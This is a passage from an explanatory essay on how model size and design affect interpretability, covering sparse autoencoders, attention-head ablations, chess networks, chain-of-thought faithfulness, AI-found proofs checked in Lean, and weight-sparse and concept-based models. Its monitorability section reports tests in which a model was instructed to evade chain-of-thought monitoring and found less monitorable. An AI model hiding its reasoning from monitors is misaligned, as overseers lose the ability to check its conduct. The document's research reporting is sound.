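The number of features is a bigger problem, because many of those in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features. Some may only be rare, since a feature for a village mentioned once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead.

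A person who spent one minute on each of the 11.7 million live features and worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 100 years. But on average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the same person could read those in five hours. The total number of parts therefore matters much more to someone who wants to check the whole model than to someone who wants to explain one answer. Researchers can also automate the labelling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for features, as Bills and colleagues did for neurons.

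### How much the features leave out

All three autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activity at that layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. We can't infer from this how much of the model's behaviour they explain. Some of the missing activity may not affect the model's answers, but some may belong to a rare feature that matters a great deal when someone asks about poisons. The 65% also describes only what the model represents at that one layer, not how earlier layers produced those features or how later layers use them.

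More computing reduces the gap. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power law, so every tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same percentage. The best use of extra computing was to increase both the number of features and the length of training, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. They had worried that the method might fail on large models for some fundamental reason, but it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. However, they enlarged only the autoencoder, and Anthropic hasn't said how many parameters Claude 3 Sonnet has, so the study can't show how the result depends on model size.

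The other group did vary model size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 and finds that larger autoencoders generally do better on several measures of quality. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarises the results as showing that larger language models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features stays the same. An autoencoder of fixed size will therefore leave more of a larger model's activity unexplained.

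This is good evidence that larger models are harder to take apart in the sense that they have more parts to find. It doesn't show that each part is harder to understand, since many of the extra features may only represent more facts.

### From features to circuits

Even a complete list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers look for circuits. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the standard methods still identified the parts involved in a model of that size, but that the researchers could only partly explain what those parts meant.

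Anthropic's researchers later traced circuits in its Claude models. Venkatesh cites their 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for the finding that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate. Even if researchers have found and clearly labeled every feature in a denser circuit, they have to follow more connections to explain a single answer.

Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention heads matters more than the model's size. In the standard design, each head has its own tables for queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of key and value tables, which saves memory. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 query heads and four sets of key and value tables in each layer, so seven heads share each set. Most of the largest models in use have this design or a similar one.

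### Six models and three tasks

The study compares three Pythia models, which have standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention. They range from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and each model does three tasks:

- **Names.** Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a mango to someone. The model has to name Mary.
- **Repeated sequences.** A random pair of tokens appears, and later its first token appears again. The model has to predict the second, which takes the circuit that continues repeated sequences.
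- **Facts.** The model completes statements such as the capital of France. Venkatesh used 493 of these, and tested each model both on the facts it knew and on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

Venkatesh removed one attention head at a time to see how much each mattered, then removed the most important ones until the model's performance had dropped by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took. A low number means a few heads are critical to the task.

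| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts this model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are the most useful comparison because they are almost the same size. The Pythia model took 22 removals on repeated sequences and 50 on the facts their families share, while the Qwen model took six and one. Parameter count can't explain the difference between the families, because even the largest Qwen model took fewer removals than the middle Pythia model, which is a fifth of its size.

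The Pythia models don't get steadily harder to take apart with size either. On the facts each model knows, the number of removals fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as size increased. On the shared facts, it fell from 135 to 50 and then rose to 93. On repeated sequences, it rose from 22 in Pythia-1.4B to 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but these models have 384 and 1,024 heads, so the share of heads removed fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. The smallest Pythia model can't do that task, so any trend there rests on only two models.

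The Qwen models also relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts, whereas in the larger Pythia models the most important heads differed between the two. This could matter for safety monitoring, because a monitor built around a particular head needs that head to do the same job when the question changes.

### What the head counts leave open

The comparison isn't controlled, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training text, tokens and training procedure as well as their attention heads. The study also presented the facts differently, as sentences for Pythia to complete and questions for Qwen2.5 to answer. Venkatesh, the study's only author, acknowledges the differences in training and says a proper test would compare matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The results show that two models of similar size can differ greatly, but not that grouped-query attention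 is the reason.

One of the main claims is also hard to check because the paper contradicts itself. Venkatesh says the circuit for facts abruptly collapses into a single bottleneck between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. As evidence, the text says the smallest Qwen model took eight removals, but the table of results gives one, and another sentence says all three Qwen models took exactly one. There is some other evidence for a change, since removing every head in the first layer cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. However, three models are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

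The removals may not be comparable either. In a Qwen model, removing one set of key and value tables disables every query head that shares it. In the paper's list of the most important heads for the name task, the top five in each Qwen model all belong to one group, which suggests that this happened. If each of the six removals in Qwen2.5-7B disabled a different group of seven, they disabled 42 query heads, more than the 28 disabled in Pythia-6.9B. Grouped-query attention might then look more concentrated only because each removal disables more heads.

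Finding a critical head is also different from explaining what it does. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for names and for facts belong to the same group in the first layer. Working out who received a mango has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so this group probably does something general. Removing heads from it can harm both tasks without showing how the model does either. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that the first-layer group matters more than an average head, but not that it is specific to either task.

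The number of removals therefore measures how concentrated a dependency is, but doesn't directly measure how easy the model is to understand. It could even mislead a researcher about coverage. If a model has backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed, a researcher may need to remove many heads even though each does something simple. Researchers found such backups while tracing the name task in a small version of GPT-2.

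There is little independent evidence on whether grouped-query attention is easier to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention designs, rates it 6 out of 10 for interpretability, the same as standard attention. But these scores are one person's ratings and mainly reflect which tools and theories exist for each design, so they are very weak evidence against Venkatesh's measurements.

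The largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 200 times as many. The tasks are also simple enough for small models to do. Keeping the task the same helps isolate the effect of size, but developers build larger models mostly for tasks that smaller ones can't do. A model with a trillion parameters may name the capital of France with a circuit as simple as a small model's, but need a far more complicated one to find a security flaw in a long program. Venkatesh leaves open whether the circuits behind deception or the pursuit of goals are as concentrated as the ones in the study.

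## Can people follow systems that outperform them?

A person can do everything that the networks in Venkatesh's study do. Chess is the best place to study systems that outperform people, because programs have played it better than any human for about twenty years. These programs also use small networks.

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, has a network of about 23 million parameters, going by the design DeepMind published. Its 19 blocks each have two tables of 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 numbers, which make 22.4 million in total, and the rest of the network adds roughly another million. Stockfish, an open program that has long been among the strongest, began to use a neural network in 2020. That network had about 10.5 million parameters, nearly all in one table of 41,024 × 256 numbers, though later versions of the network are several times larger. Leela Chess Zero is an open program similar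 to AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-1 had.

Language models much larger than Leela have played much worse, so you can't pick the winner of a chess game by counting parameters. In August 2025 Kaggle, a website for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for general-purpose models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters, about 9,000 times as many as Leela. It lost all four games of its first match within a few moves because it couldn't find legal ones. Newer language models may play far better.

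Some of a chess program's strength also comes from outside the network. Leela's network takes one position and assigns each legal move a probability. The program then explores the likely continuations, running the network again on the positions it reaches. A person can read these lines of play like any other chess analysis, but the network's evaluation at the end of each line comes without an explanation.

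Stockfish became harder to understand as it became stronger. Before 2020, it evaluated positions using rules that programmers had written, such as a bonus for a rook with no pawns in its way, and a player could look up which rules had decided the evaluation. The network that gradually replaced those rules evaluates positions better, but nobody can look up the reasons for its evaluations in the same way. The change from written rules to learned weights made Stockfish harder to understand, even though the network was less than a tenth the size of GPT-1.

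### What people have learned from chess networks

If AlphaZero had learned chess through concepts unlike any that people use, even a truthful explanation of its moves would be hard to follow. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether a particular concept, such as king safety, can be read from it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that they found a broad range of human chess concepts and mapped when in training and where in the network each one appeared. Because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, this is better evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts than similar findings about language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

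However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A supermarket could probably work out from a woman's shopping how many children she has, even if she never thought about that number in the shop. Finding human concepts in AlphaZero also doesn't rule out its having concepts that no human player has.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, represented as directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept only concepts that helped another network learn to choose the same moves and that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind.

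All four grandmasters improved. If nobody had learned anything and each was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. That makes luck a fairly weak explanation, although some of the improvement could have come from practice. The test also used positions the researchers picked to illustrate the concepts, so it doesn't show that the grandmasters went on to win more games. Because the researchers discarded concepts they couldn't teach to a network, we can't tell what share of AlphaZero's ideas a person could learn. Schut and colleagues do show that people can learn at least some new concepts from a superhuman system.

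A chess player chooses a move by imagining it, then the reply, then her next move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network does something similar before the program has explored any continuations. They used tactical positions in which the network strongly preferred one line. The network's activity on the squares of certain future moves was unusually important for its choice of the current move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe of the network's activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

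The 2025 study of Leela extended this to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. But Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithms, and they chose complex positions, where look-ahead was most likely to matter. In quieter positions Leela may rely more on rules of thumb. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that such learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead. A researcher who has worked out how Leela looks ahead could therefore still predict the wrong move. This research is progress on a network of 109 million parameters, but it is still far from explaining why Leela prefers one quiet move to another.

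### Reading a model's reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which Leela can't. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. People can usually read it, but it helps them understand the model only if the model depends on it to reach its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning influences their answers by comparing the answers with and without it. If a model gives the same answer either way, the reasoning probably had little influence. The researchers expected larger models to rely on it less, because those models can solve more problems without it, but reliance fell with size only from 13 billion parameters upwards. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so the models probably weren't storing useful information in the exact wording.

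These are old models now, and the measure has a serious flaw. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test on other models and found that the decline began below 7 billion parameters in Meta's Llama 2. When corrected for a model's preference for particular answer choices, the measure rose closely in line with the model's accuracy. A capable model can therefore score badly just because it already knows the answer. An adult can multiply 20 by 30 without paper, but that doesn't make her written working false.

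More recent evidence doesn't show a simple effect of size. *Lie to Me* (2026) used another model, Claude Sonnet, to judge how faithful the written reasoning of 12 models was. The number of active parameters accounted for only 7% of the variation in scores. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but the first scored 56.3% and the second 81.0%. The two highest-scoring models were DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%), with 37 billion active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b (84.9%), with 5.1 billion. But both have far more total parameters than the 32-billion-parameter models, so a comparison by total count might give a different result, and perhaps even favour larger models.

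OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* examines monitorability, or how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could get the same level of skill and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, although this takes more computing overall. The larger model is harder to monitor, probably because it does more of the work without writing it down.

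In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure whether a person can follow a model's reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). They had a language model grade the reasoning of several of the best models of the time on difficult problems, and the grades were high. They warn that these results describe how models reason by default, and that developers still need separate tests for a model that tries to avoid detection.

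The trend since then is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had broadly deployed, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model can thus behave better while its reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI says auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. It hasn't said how many parameters either model has, so we can't tell whether size contributed to the change.

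A network's design may matter more than its size. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token's vector through the same layers several times. Repeating a layer adds steps of computation but no parameters, so a model's reasoning could become much harder to follow while its parameter count stayed the same. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

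### Correct before anyone understands it

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with many results found by AI systems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by a model it hadn't released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

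Many of the results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%.

To trust a proof in Lean, people need to understand what it claims to prove, but not how the argument works. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had long been unable to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement in Lean is nine lines. A mathematician who has read those nine lines and trusts the checker can use the result without reading the paper.

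In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this an appeal to authority. He believes results that Lean has verified, but says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't read, but in the past somebody had usually read and understood the proof.

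That may not be true of OpenAI's results. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his own work easier by removing some technical complications. But he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had finished checking it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in the same report that it matters in mathematics to know why something is true as well as that it is true.

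Some of the manuscripts are hard to follow because they are badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. We can't infer much from either complaint about how hard the ideas are, since a better writer might explain the same proof clearly.

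The written paper may also explain a different proof from the one the computer checked. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with accompanying Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the code don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician could study the paper carefully and still not know why the verified proof works.

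### From 17 million lines to six pages

A more extreme case followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and says that all the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on one particular line. He had worked with Claude, and he released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

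Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody could yet explain the claimed proof, including Alpöge, who said he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take someone working 2,000 hours a year nearly 24 years.

Most of those lines turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He also admitted that he had been joking when he said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the original, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take about five weeks. They also produced a version that puts readability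 first, which is about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

Explanations in ordinary mathematical language came almost as quickly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The unfinished guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and a 15-step outline by Rubinstein.

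According to Root.cz, one of the central ideas is to build mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict. As a much simpler example, a positive whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million. The full argument uses this kind of conflict to derive the necessary estimates about the zeta function.

On 2 December, 12 days after Alpöge's announcement, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note on the proof. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), it leaves out the computational detail to show the central mechanism. It is too early to say how much other mathematicians will understand from it. In Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a round-up of the first reactions, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling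 the ideas to take years.

The length of the explanation depends on its purpose, as it does for the network that adds modulo 113. Nobody could have guessed from the 17 million lines that six pages might be enough to explain the main idea.

The concepts also seem mostly familiar. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Caraiani says the proof is in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Claude's use of human concepts is less surprising than AlphaZero's, since Claude learned from what mathematicians had written. A system that developed its own mathematics from scratch might be much harder to follow.

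Mathematicians have relied on AI systems to produce most of these explanations, which is a small test of whether AI assistants could help people keep up with more capable systems. The results so far are promising. Part of the work can be trusted because Lean can check that the code still proves the theorem each time an AI system shortens it. But Lean can't check whether an explanation in English matches the code, and according to Root.cz, no independent person has fully reviewed the two long accounts.

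Most other questions people will want to ask a very capable system have no equivalent of Lean. If a system proposes a plan for a country's power grid, nobody can define in nine lines what makes the plan safe, and no program can check every step of the argument for the plan.

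## Can a large model be built to be easier to understand?

If nobody can check a very capable system's answers, developers could instead try to train it so that people can read how it reaches them. This might work, since one of the two skull networks was much easier to understand than the other at the same size. But that network was bred by hand, which isn't practical for a language model. OpenAI and Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, have tried to make transformers easier to understand by changing how they train them.

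The models OpenAI has built to be easier to understand are tiny by current standards, but researchers can trace some of their behaviour to single weights. Guide Labs has trained a model with 8 billion parameters, but its method explains only the last step of the computation.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every number in a token's vector, so even a small network has far too many connections to trace by hand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe transformers they trained at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in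 1,000. Most of their experiments used 8 layers and a width of 2,048, which gives about 400 million parameters by the formula for transformers. Keeping one in 1,000 would leave about 400,000.

*SparseGPT* also set weights to zero, but only after training, when the network had already learned to spread its computations over many neurons. A network trained with a low limit on connections can't spread its computations as easily, because every extra connection counts toward the limit.

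The models learned from Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

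The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, then copies the second neuron's record to the end of the text.

A good explanation should also predict mistakes. One of the models decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long lists inside other lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than the circuit's small size.

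Even so, the parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers' description leaves out other parts with 1,217 more. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Larger networks, simpler circuits

When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of parameters but kept the number of nonzero ones the same, their models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. A wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. It also takes hardly any more space to describe. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, and doubling the total number of weights adds only one bit per nonzero weight.

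The models with more parameters therefore had simpler explanations, though nearly all the added parameters were zeros. When the researchers kept the parameter count fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, the circuits shrank but the predictions got worse. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The researchers also gave the models an ordinary table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Its purpose is easy to understand, and like keeping facts outside the network, it frees the sparse weights for other work.

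The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in units built to multiply full tables of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Sparse models make poor use of the fast units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They also haven't found a way to keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and GPT-3 has thousands of times that many.

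OpenAI's researchers therefore don't expect to build their best models this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls the cost of training "terrible" and says having to train a new model is a downside they accept because the circuits are so clean. The researchers would like to train sparse models up to GPT-3's level of ability and use them to learn what to look for in ordinary models.

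Gao and colleagues have also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model along with translators between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, so that the sparse model wouldn't have to cover everything the ordinary one can do.

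Ordinary models may need fewer changes to be understandable than this work assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that circuits made of feed-forward neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and traces circuits directly through the neurons. But a circuit with few neurons is easy to explain only if each neuron has a clear meaning, and most of GPT-4's explanations of single neurons scored poorly.

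### Small circuits can mislead

A small circuit may show how a network *could* do a task rather than how it does it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than ordinary models. The advantage was clear on two pronoun tasks and weak on one question-mark task.

Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it was about a man and "when" if it was about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this from the stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that got more than 95% of the answers right. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 parts. A commenter on the post explains that a search that can switch off any parts of a large network can find a combination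 that produces almost any answer.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The examples used to search for circuits always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Studying one of those circuits would give a researcher a clear but incorrect explanation of how the model chooses pronouns.

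Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He also set the switched-off parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues kept them at their average activity. He suspects their choice gives more faithful circuits, but also larger ones, with about 100 parts for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by not starting from a task. They removed one weight at a time and found the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing when the weight matters, such as near "called", "shouted" and similar words. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than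 a quarter.

In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably. The fairest comparison is between a sparse model of Drori's, where 9.6% passed reliably, and an ordinary model of the same design, where 1.5% did. Out of every 1,000 weights in the ordinary model, about 985 have no reliable rule. In the sparse one, about 980 are zero, and 18 of the other 20 have no reliable rule. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer weights to explain. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

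### Building named concepts into a model

Guide Labs keeps the transformer's layers dense and adds a module just before the model converts its final vector into probabilities. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it rebuilds the vector as a sum:

vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the company built by using software to label a huge collection of text. Each has a name, a description and a direction that the model learns in training. The module estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies its direction by that amount and adds up the results. About 100,000 discovered concepts work the same way, but they have no names in advance, and the model learns them to cover what the known ones miss. The residual is whatever neither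 set of concepts captures.

The last step of a language model is a weighted sum, so the score of each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. If the model writes "goal", a user could see that a concept for football added 3 points to that word's score. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token. A sparse autoencoder gives a similar list, but researchers train it after the language model has been trained, while Guide Labs' model uses these concepts to make its predictions.

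### Four measures and a scaling law

Madsen and colleagues use four measures of how well the module works. **Concept loss** is its error in detecting which known concepts a passage contains. **Independence loss** measures how much the known and discovered parts rise and fall together, so a lower value means that they overlap less. **Alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, given by another language model, of how well the tokens that a known concept promotes match its name and description. **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts:

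contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|).

If the three parts contribute 3, 4 and 1 points, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875.

The researchers trained ordinary language models and diffusion models, which fill in blank tokens in any order, over a thousandfold range of computing. They fitted each measure *m* to the number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *D*:

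*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A* ÷ *P*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β).

Here *e* is the value the measure approaches as *P* and *D* grow, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for measures that should rise.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four measures improved with scale. More parameters mainly improved the detection of concepts and the separation of known concepts from discovered ones, while more training text mainly improved the match with human labels. Concept contribution depended on both. A joint law, which uses both parameter count and the amount of training text, accounts for 62% to 94% of the variation between the trained models, compared with 49% to 75% for a law that uses only the total amount of computing. Some improvement in fit was almost guaranteed, because the joint law has five adjustable constants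 instead of three.

A better test is whether the laws could forecast the company's largest model, Steerling-8B.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from computing alone | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
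| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs says that the independence loss was better than predicted. It was better than the forecast from compute alone, but more than twice the joint law's forecast. The joint law was also less accurate than the compute-only forecast on alignment and only slightly more accurate on concept contribution, so its better fit to small models didn't make it better at forecasting a large one.

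Steerling-8B isn't a clean test of either law, because Guide Labs changed its training method partway through. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the independence loss was 1.91. The company then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a revised penalty for overlap, fewer active concepts and more pressure to avoid the residual, which lowered the loss to 1.55. Training the model to follow instructions then raised the loss to 2.86, worse than both forecasts, so the known and discovered concepts overlap most in the version that people would chat with. Alignment and concept contribution improved slightly in that last stage.

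### What the measures miss

The four measures show how well the module does the job Guide Labs designed it for, but a model can score well on them and still be hard to understand. Concept contribution, for example, includes the contribution of discovered concepts, which have no human label. Removing the residual would raise this score to 1, the maximum, without explaining anything new.

A low concept loss is also easy to get when most concepts are absent from most passages. Suppose a typical passage contains ten of the 33,000 concepts. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same one-in-3,300 chance of being present would have a loss of about 0.003, so Steerling-8B's 0.002 may be less impressive than it looks. The independence loss depends on the size of the numbers involved. Halving every number in the known part would cut this loss to a quarter without making the two parts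 any more distinct.

Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own direction. But to save parameters, they fit the directions of all the roughly 100,000 discovered concepts into a 256-dimensional space, so the directions must overlap heavily.

The module's most serious limit is that it explains only how the final vector becomes a token. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the transformer that produces the vector may be as opaque as any other. If the model recommends a medicine, the module might show that a concept for heart disease raised the score of the medicine's name, but not how the model inferred that the patient had heart disease. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Also, most of their known concepts are topics, which are more useful for describing what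 a text is about than for following an argument.

A label may also be incomplete. The researchers give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The module would correctly show how much the concept added to a score, but a user who read the label would misunderstand why.

The researchers tested whether the concepts affect what the model writes by turning them up and examining the output. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how far the researchers turned them up. They then trained the model to respond when a concept is turned up. A language model rated the new output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read, and the combined score was 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

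### What interpretability costs

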